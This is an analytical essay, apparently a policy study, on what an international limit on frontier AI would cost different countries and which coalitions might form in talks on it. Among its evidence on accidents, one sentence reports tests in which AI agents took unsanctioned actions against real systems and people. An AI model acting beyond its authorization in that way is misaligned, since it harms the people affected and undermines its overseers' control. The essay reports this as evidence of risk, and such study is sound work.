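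Under a limit on frontier AI, a country may lose revenue and investment. It may also lose a strategic lead or, if it is behind, its chance to catch up. And it waits longer for any benefits better AI would bring to medicine and economic growth. The risks are accidents with systems that people fail to control, misuse by criminals or armies, job loss, and dependence on or domination by those who control the strongest models.

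Losing a lead is an unusual cost because a lead is relative. If a limit lets China draw level with the United States, the United States loses roughly what China gains, so adding up each country's losses would overstate the cost to the world. Cost and exposure also overlap, since falling behind a rival is a cost if the limit causes it and exposure if the absence of a limit does.

### Where the computing and the money are

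Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, and the location of these chips is better documented than most of what a limit would affect. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022, and China about 10%. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18% of the chips, but many of them are less powerful.

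The figures for China are uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future in AI, gives China 5% of world AI computing capacity measured by performance and 11% measured by electricity, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of AI computing, had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total.

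*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

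The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, on data centres in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, or roughly 0.3% of US GDP. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as the two American companies.

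The cost of a limit differs from both investment and current revenue. Companies that stop building data centres can put the money into something else, so they lose only the extra return they expected from AI. Current revenue leaves out the growth companies expected when they decided to spend several times the revenue of the two leading developers.

The chip suppliers probably have more at stake relative to national income. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. South Korea makes much of their memory, the Netherlands has the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. Exports of AI-enabling goods reached $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of world trade, and most came from Asia, according to an Allianz Trade report described in *US AI imports surge, report finds* (Cueto, 2026). But that category includes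 far more than a limit would threaten. World Trade Atlas notes, about similar data, that customs codes can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

Elsewhere, much of the computing capacity a limit would threaten is still only planned. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Indiana site shared by Amazon and Anthropic. Europe 2031 counts announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 2.5 in Brazil. The whole world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Some of these projects will probably never be built.

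Data centres are often foreign-owned. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes a company's home country from the country where it operates, and warns that neither connection is enough on its own to give a government control. If a limit idled an American-owned site in Abu Dhabi, shareholders in the United States and power suppliers in the Emirates would both lose money.

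### How the design shifts the bill

Governments could cap the largest training runs, halt frontier training altogether, or set a ceiling on all AI computing. Different countries would bear most of the cost under each option.

A cap would at first bind very few developers, starting with the leader. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts a database in which the United States and China account for nearly all the training computation of frontier models. Developers below the cap could keep improving their models until they reached it, so the cap would shrink the American lead while doing little to hold China back.

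Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months or more, and a halt would keep them behind. How much China would lose depends on whether it would otherwise have caught up. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. If so, a halt might keep China from falling further behind. But the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chip output, so the Chinese government may rate its chances of catching up more highly than the chip estimates suggest.

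American developers would save some money under a halt. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and part of that went on research and training. Developers could also keep selling their existing models, and no competitor could win their customers by releasing a better one. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting stronger models would probably lose the most.

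A ceiling on all AI computing would also restrict inference (running finished models for users) and would affect many more countries. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Europe 2031 forecasts that world capacity will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. If governments froze it at 30 gigawatts, they would rule out more than nine tenths of that. Chip suppliers would lose most of their expected orders, and the Gulf states would lose their projects. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that even a one-year delay in opening would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, over 5% of its value.

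Governments would also have to divide the ceiling. A split based on existing capacity would give the United States around 70% and India very little. A split based on population would give India about 18% of the 30 gigawatts, or a little over 5 gigawatts, roughly what companies have announced there.

Even a narrow cap might impose some costs on countries without frontier developers, because inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart point out that a government determined to cheat could link many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large training run. One remedy is to restrict the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently help train a large model, so its owner would keep much of the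 income.

Rules that stop short of a cap would be far less of a burden. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing and estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. The estimate is rough and excludes demands for a pause.

### Who is exposed to what

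People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), so a dangerous model can do harm far from where its developer trained it. Some of the evidence on accidents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 reported nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues cite these cases in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

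Countries differ more in their dependence on AI built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied advanced or regionally important economies that have no frontier developer. These countries have to govern models that foreign companies build and that their own governments can neither license nor tax. Only 22% of the provisions the researchers found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues also report the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that such countries absorb the disruption from AI but capture few of the gains.

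Job losses may follow a different pattern. India sells office work to foreign companies, so it could lose jobs to a model that its customers use in London or New York. A poor country where most people farm has fewer such jobs to lose, though it may have less money to protect its hospitals and banks from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the danger that rivalry over AI leads to war. Taiwan would be the most exposed because of its location. A conflict there would also interrupt chip supplies, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States.

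In the table, D marks cells based mainly on data and J marks cells based on judgement. The last column excludes any catastrophe that would harm all countries alike.

| Group | Revenue and investment at stake | Lead, or chance to catch up | Most expensive design | Other exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High (D) | Largest lead to lose (D) | Ceiling on all computing (J) | Misuse and job loss, little dependence (J) |
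| China | Much lower than the American stake (D) | A chance to catch up, of disputed value (J) | Halt or ceiling (J) | American domination, war over Taiwan (J) |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | High for their size, above all in Taiwan (J) | Little (J) | Ceiling (J) | War, for Taiwan especially (J) |
| Gulf hosts | 8.5 gigawatts announced (D) | Hopes of becoming computing centres (J) | Ceiling (J) | Dependence on foreign chips and models (J) |
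| EU, Britain and other middle powers | Low, with about 5% of computing in Europe (D) | Small chance of catching up (J) | Ceiling (J) | Dependence on foreign developers (D) |
| India and Brazil | Low now, but 7.5 gigawatts announced (D) | Some chance, mostly in the long run (J) | Ceiling (J) | Dependence, and job loss in India's office services (J) |
| Low-income countries | Very low (J) | None soon (J) | Whichever most delays useful AI (J) | Dependence, weak defences against misuse (J) |

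### When everyone faces the same catastrophe

The gravest danger Rendall and colleagues describe is that humanity loses control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. That would threaten Kenya about as much as California. If this danger makes up most of the total risk from AI, countries are about equally exposed, and the grid that sorted them in the climate talks loses one of its two dimensions. Governments would then differ mainly in what a limit would cost them and in how likely they think the catastrophe is.

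Suppose a limit costs a leading country 1.5% of its future income and costs a country without frontier developers 0.2%. In each country, it prevents local harm worth 0.3% of future income. It also halves the probability of a catastrophe that would destroy all future income everywhere. The table shows each country's net gain as a percentage of its future income. All the numbers are invented.

| Probability of catastrophe, in the government's view | Leading country | Country without frontier developers |
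|---|---|---|
| 4% | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| 0.1% | -1.15 | +0.15 |

Doubling the local harm adds 0.3 to every result but turns no loss into a gain. A change of belief can turn the leading country's loss into a gain, because that country benefits from the limit only if it puts the probability of the risk above 2.4%. In the grid, a government that takes the risk seriously is a pusher if its costs are low and an intermediate if they are high. A government that doubts the risk is a bystander if its costs are low and a dragger if they are high.

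Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could use skin cancer rates to measure exposure to ozone loss, but nobody has a comparable measure of exposure to losing control of AI. Governments have to rely on experts, who disagree. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. But some philosophers, including David Thorstad, reject the prediction that AI would then improve itself explosively, which is the usual reason for expecting people to lose control quickly.

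A government's belief about the danger of AI may also depend partly on what a limit would cost its country. A government whose companies are spending $670 billion a year on data centres has a reason to prefer the experts who say the danger is small. If so, the two remaining differences between countries, cost and belief, are linked, and countries facing high costs will also tend to doubt the danger.

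### Could a limit cost more than it saves?

The main argument that a halt could do harm is about growth. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. On that forecast, each year of a halt would postpone about ten ordinary years of progress, and people would die of diseases that doctors could otherwise have treated. Over half of the experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

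Suppose that AI without limits would raise world growth from 3 to 10% a year. A one-year halt would then leave the world about 6% poorer than without the halt, for as long as the fast growth lasted. The halt would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing everything by about six percentage points. If AI raised growth only to 4%, a reduction of one point would be enough.

Sceptics of rapid growth point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer. If they are right, delay costs less, but AI may also become dangerous more slowly. The forecasts that imply the highest costs from a limit are largely the same ones that imply the greatest need for it. A cap or a halt would leave today's models in use, so the world would lose only the additional benefit of better ones.

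A second argument concerns who would lead if the limit failed. Anthropic warns that if China caught up with or overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that such governments are more likely to hide failures, which makes accidents more likely. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is strong against a limit that only democracies would obey, but much weaker if inspectors could also enforce the limit in China. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose a race anyway, and that China does not yet appear determined to race.

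The poorest countries have almost no AI revenue to lose, so by that measure a limit would cost them very little. But where doctors and teachers are scarce, a cheap and competent AI system could be worth more than in a rich country, and these countries could lose more from a long delay than figures for computing and investment indicate.

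## Which coalitions might form over a limit on frontier AI?

No governments appear to be negotiating a limit on frontier AI as of December 2026, so the coalitions that might form in such talks can only be inferred. Governments have formed several groups to discuss AI, but these deal mostly with access to the technology, trade in its components, or human rights. Their statements give some idea of what each country would ask for in talks on a limit.

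### Groups that already exist

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries at its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights and child protection. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Yang's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The session ended with a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated text.

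Developing countries spoke there through the G77. Uruguay, which also speaks for the group in this year's climate talks, delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). During the preparations in May, the G77 (2026) had insisted that every part of the discussion keep "a clear and explicit development orientation". BRICS leaders took a similar position in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, asking for AI governance centred on the UN and fair access to the technology.

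China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members' priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that want AI projects with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. They also want AI to be safe, but none of these priorities involves restraining developers.

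The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on the chips, minerals and energy that AI requires. It began in December 2025 with the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which treats reliable supply chains as a matter of economic security. It now has 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At the group's second summit in June 2026, 35 economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supporting a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and investment in new data centres. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. The statement's wording is softer than that, because the signatories never renounce strict rules. Still, of all these texts, the joint statement is the hardest to reconcile with a cap.

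The international AI summits have also moved away from the dangers of frontier AI, which were the focus of the first summit, in Britain in 2023. In Paris in 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, tried to shift the discussion towards AI's opportunities, and the United States did not sign the declaration. The next summit, in New Delhi, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk.

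| Group | Participants | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 country delegations in 2026 | Access, capacity and rights |
| G77 and China | More than 130 developing countries | Access and development |
| WAICO | 37 countries | Access and training |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan | Trade and supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | 35 economies | Investment and light regulation |
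| AI summits | Varies from year to year | Safety at first, now mostly voluntary measures and adoption |

None of these groups seems to have asked for a limit on how capable AI models may become. The only governments that have agreed at the highest level to restrict any use of AI are the two where most frontier developers are based.

### The United States and China, together or against each other

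At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general, and its name does not imply a plan to restrict systems far smarter than people.

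Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise leaves both countries free to train whatever models they like, which probably made it easier to give.

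Bessent said in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI first.

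If the United States and China did act together, they would probably demand a limit for everyone, because a limit on themselves alone would eventually let a third country overtake them. They would have enormous leverage, since they could withhold their models, chips and markets from anyone who refused. If they stay opposed, each will probably prefer rules that restrain the other. American export controls already slow Chinese training without slowing training by American companies, while a cap on the largest training runs would restrain American developers first. So far, the evidence suggests that the two countries will stay opposed but share a few precautions.

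### Followers who want to catch up

BASIC resisted a cap on emissions because its members' economies were still growing. Countries that hope to build frontier models could resist an AI limit for a similar reason. They would probably ask for a looser limit than the leaders, an expiry date, or technology in return for accepting the limit. They could gain leverage by threatening to stay out, because a capable country outside the agreement could eventually train the models that members had agreed not to train.

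Some of the language for such a demand is already in use. According to CADE, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue stressed in their summary the need to move beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that open-source AI offered developing countries a way to build systems suited to local needs (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Even countries that will never train a powerful model could therefore resist a limit on publishing such models.

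But the four members of BASIC are divided on AI. Brazil, South Africa and China belong to WAICO, while India is not on SESEC's list of members. India has instead signed the Pax Silica Declaration (New India Abroad, *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*) and the June statement on AI opportunity (Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains*, 2026). The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and India, have also issued a declaration on AI. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* names nine member states, but not India.

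India may expect American chips to help it catch up faster than other developing countries' votes would. A cap on training could change that, because the chips would be worth less to India if it could not use them for the largest training runs. China's position is also awkward, because it trails the United States but is far ahead of everyone else. A cap near China's present level would suit it much better than it would suit Brazil.

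### Suppliers and hosts

Countries that make chips or host data centres would be in much the same position as oil exporters in the climate talks, because they would lose sales if others cut back. They would probably ask for compensation for cancelled orders and for no restrictions on the use of finished models. They could also obstruct an agreement more effectively than most oil exporters can. An agreement to track new chips, for example, would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan.

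Many of them already meet in Pax Silica. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia took part in the first summit, with Taiwan as a guest. The article lists the Dutch among the signatories, but they seem to have signed only six months later, when IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) named them as new members with Germany and Argentina. The June statement promises cross-border investment and wider access to computing power, which one would expect suppliers and hosts to want.

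It is less clear that they form a coalition of their own. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes individual deals with its partners, and notes complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. The partners have organised around their main customer and have no obvious forum for resisting it.

The United States could use some of the same arrangements to enforce a limit if it wanted one. Bean describes a project to speed AI-related goods through ports, beginning in Panama, and notes that the shipping data could also help enforce export controls. In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed another declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. It provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries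 sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The suppliers have accepted American coordination so far, but these agreements have not yet required them to give up many sales.

### States that want strict limits

No government seems to have presented the others with a demanding text on AI, as the small island states did on climate. Countries without a frontier developer could call for strict limits with little harm to their own industries. A group of these countries would probably demand a binding cap, independent tests and a say in when the cap could rise.

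The best evidence for it comes from domestic law. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. However, the prohibitions in their sample covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on their findings. The 41 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition also focus on use and want to base AI governance on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

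No AI equivalent of AOSIS has appeared, perhaps because no group of countries has a special claim to speak for the victims of a catastrophe that would strike everyone, as the Maldives could when rising seas threatened its coast. Membership in an AI bloc would depend on each government's beliefs about the risk, and an election can change those much faster than an island's exposure to rising seas changes.

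A government that wanted to play AOSIS's role in talks on AI could build on existing work. AOSIS relied on outside lawyers, and such a government could also draw on outside help. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, have already written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Public opinion might help too. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, though little data exists for most countries. In 1995, a draft and some sympathy got AOSIS onto the agenda, but it did not get the cuts it asked for.

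### States that want access and a share of the benefits

A coalition of developing countries requires the least guesswork, because its members have already stated their demand. The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that poorer countries risk depending on foreign systems, some of which companies have trained on those countries' own data. It asked for a framework for sharing the benefits and said that a handful of large economies could not decide the matter alone.

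Small delegations are a problem in talks on AI, as they were in the climate talks. In April 2026, during the second round of consultations, the G77 asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Dialogue (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). The LDCs made similar requests in the climate talks. Smaller forums can leave them out entirely. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American, the others were rich, and none was African.

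Poorer states have an advantage in numbers, and the United States and China are competing for their business. The United States promotes its technology through the American AI Exports Program, while China offers membership in WAICO. Ten of WAICO's 37 members are on the UN's current list of least developed countries, but only two of the 37, Cuba and Dominica, belong to AOSIS. SESEC questions whether the members will gain real influence or simply adopt Chinese-led standards, since most have limited technology of their own.

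None of this shows whether they would support a limit, which would probably depend on what they were offered in exchange. They might well accept a limit on other countries' training runs if it came with cheap access to existing models, much as the LDCs supported emission cuts that others would make. They would have good reason to oppose a limit that delayed useful systems and gave them nothing in return.

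### Who would sign first?

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could be added to the council later. The researchers want as many countries as possible to join the agreement, but want changes to it to require the approval of as few as possible. They expect most countries to follow the two leaders. The coalition could offer hesitant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that still refused.

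The proposed rules would reach far beyond the two leaders. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A university in Nairobi or a hospital group in São Paulo could own enough chips to be covered by this rule. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their plan and that the political will for it does not exist. They describe a gradual path towards it.

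The arrangement resembles the final meeting of five leaders at Copenhagen and would probably provoke the same complaint about exclusion, which the South Centre has already made about AI. But the five leaders needed the conference to adopt their text, while the United States and China could apply an AI agreement to themselves the day they signed it.

Finke considers a wider group of the NATO countries and China, with some less capable states still outside. The members would limit training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for loosening the limit. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with a year under the UNFCCC. Finke based the notice period on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest so far took about four months.

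NATO is a strange basis for an AI agreement, though. It includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so most of the chip supply chain would start outside the agreement. India and the Gulf states would too. Finke leaves these countries out to test whether an agreement could survive without them, and expects the members to press other countries to sign.

### Could middle powers lead?

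A third approach would start with countries that have no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues think these countries could develop the tools to support a treaty, such as shared definitions, tests and incident reports, before governments agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit. They do not think these countries could write a binding treaty for the leading companies by themselves.

Anton Leicht thinks that using middle powers' laws to restrain frontier developers was never very promising and is now harmful. He points to repeated delays in applying the EU's AI Act and argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as essential. He thinks these countries should regulate how people use AI instead. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that meaningful coordination is impossible as long as private companies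 hold the data on what models can do and rivalry rules out binding commitments. They think it will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders.

The disagreement is partly about whether a large market can change an AI model itself or only its paperwork. When the EU passed its data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems and used the new versions everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that an AI company can sell the same model worldwide and supply extra documents in Europe, so European rules change little elsewhere. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself. They argue that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the European standard would apply everywhere.

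Even if the second view is right, safety measures are very different from a cap. A company can comply with the code and then train a larger model, and it can leave a market whose rules it dislikes. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more leverage, because it could withhold equipment as well as access to customers. But those three countries have joined an American partnership meant to keep supplies moving. Leicht's criticism therefore seems right about a cap that the United States opposes, but it is weaker if the United States wants a cap and needs allies to help enforce it.

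### If a treaty listed developer states

Kyoto's exemption for developing countries gave very different states a common interest in keeping it. An AI treaty that limited "developer states" and exempted all others could create a similar common interest. India, the Emirates and Kenya have very different AI industries, but each would benefit if no exempt country ever had to accept a limit. If India then approached the frontier and the leading states wanted to reclassify it as a developer state, the other exempt states might resist as fiercely as developing countries resisted Argentina's voluntary target in 1998.

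The coalitions would depend heavily on where governments drew the line. A California law reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Schwab and colleagues estimate that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold, so they count neither country as a home of frontier developers. Scher and colleagues' upper limit is a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴. A list based on that limit would probably include more countries, and France would have a reason to dispute the threshold.

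An exemption would also fail faster than it did under Kyoto. Moving a steelworks to a country without a carbon price takes years and shifts only that plant's emissions. But if the Emirates were exempt from a limit on AI, an American company that already owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi could train its next model there, and a cap in the United States might achieve very little.

Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same threshold to every country, but that might create another grievance. Existing models could generally stay in use, including many that companies had trained above the threshold, while an Indian company could not lawfully train one on the same scale. BASIC complained that rich countries had filled the atmosphere before asking others to stop, and countries behind in AI could make much the same complaint. Their disadvantage might shrink as better methods let developers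 get more from the same computing, but the proposal would also restrict research into those methods.

### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, and one more emitter makes warming slightly worse. Very few countries can build frontier AI, but a single one outside the limit could defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. An AI agreement therefore needs fewer members than a climate treaty, but it is less likely to work if one important country stays out.

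Blocs may have a much smaller role in an agreement with so few essential members. Two governments can negotiate without them, and the other countries might learn of the result only from the news.

Security rivalry over AI also has no close parallel in the climate talks. Cheating on an AI limit might give a country a decisive military advantage, whereas cheating on emissions brings only a modest commercial one. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they count missiles and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong, so two rivals could each believe that the other was ahead. Finke expects the main penalty for breaking an agreement to be damage to a country's reputation, which seems a weak deterrent for a country that fears its rival is ahead. Inspection, which was one dispute among several in the climate talks, would probably have to be settled first in AI talks.

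Rivalry may also explain the existing groups better than cost does. Brazil and India both have modest AI industries and large plans, yet Brazil chose China's organisation, WAICO, while India chose the American partnership, which Argentina also joined. Russia, Belarus and Iran are all in WAICO. But these memberships cost very little, and a country might choose differently if a cap threatened its data centres. BASIC formed only when an emissions cap seemed close.

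Several countries outside the leading pair control something essential to AI, whereas the small islands had nothing that the large emitters needed. Taiwan is the most important of them. It is not a member of the UN and could not take part in the Global Dialogue as a state, though it does take part in Pax Silica. It would therefore be hard to include Taiwan, where most of the chips are finished, in a UN treaty on frontier AI.

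Governments also do not have to use a forum that works by consensus. Tuvalu could halt a session in Copenhagen because the parties needed everyone's agreement to proceed. If the United States and China negotiated alone, neither Tuvalu nor the G77 could halt the talks. Poor countries would lose the one procedural power that the climate talks gave them, while the chip suppliers would keep their leverage. The United States is leaving the UNFCCC and seems unlikely to choose a large UN forum for AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the UN's next dialogue on AI is not until May 2027.
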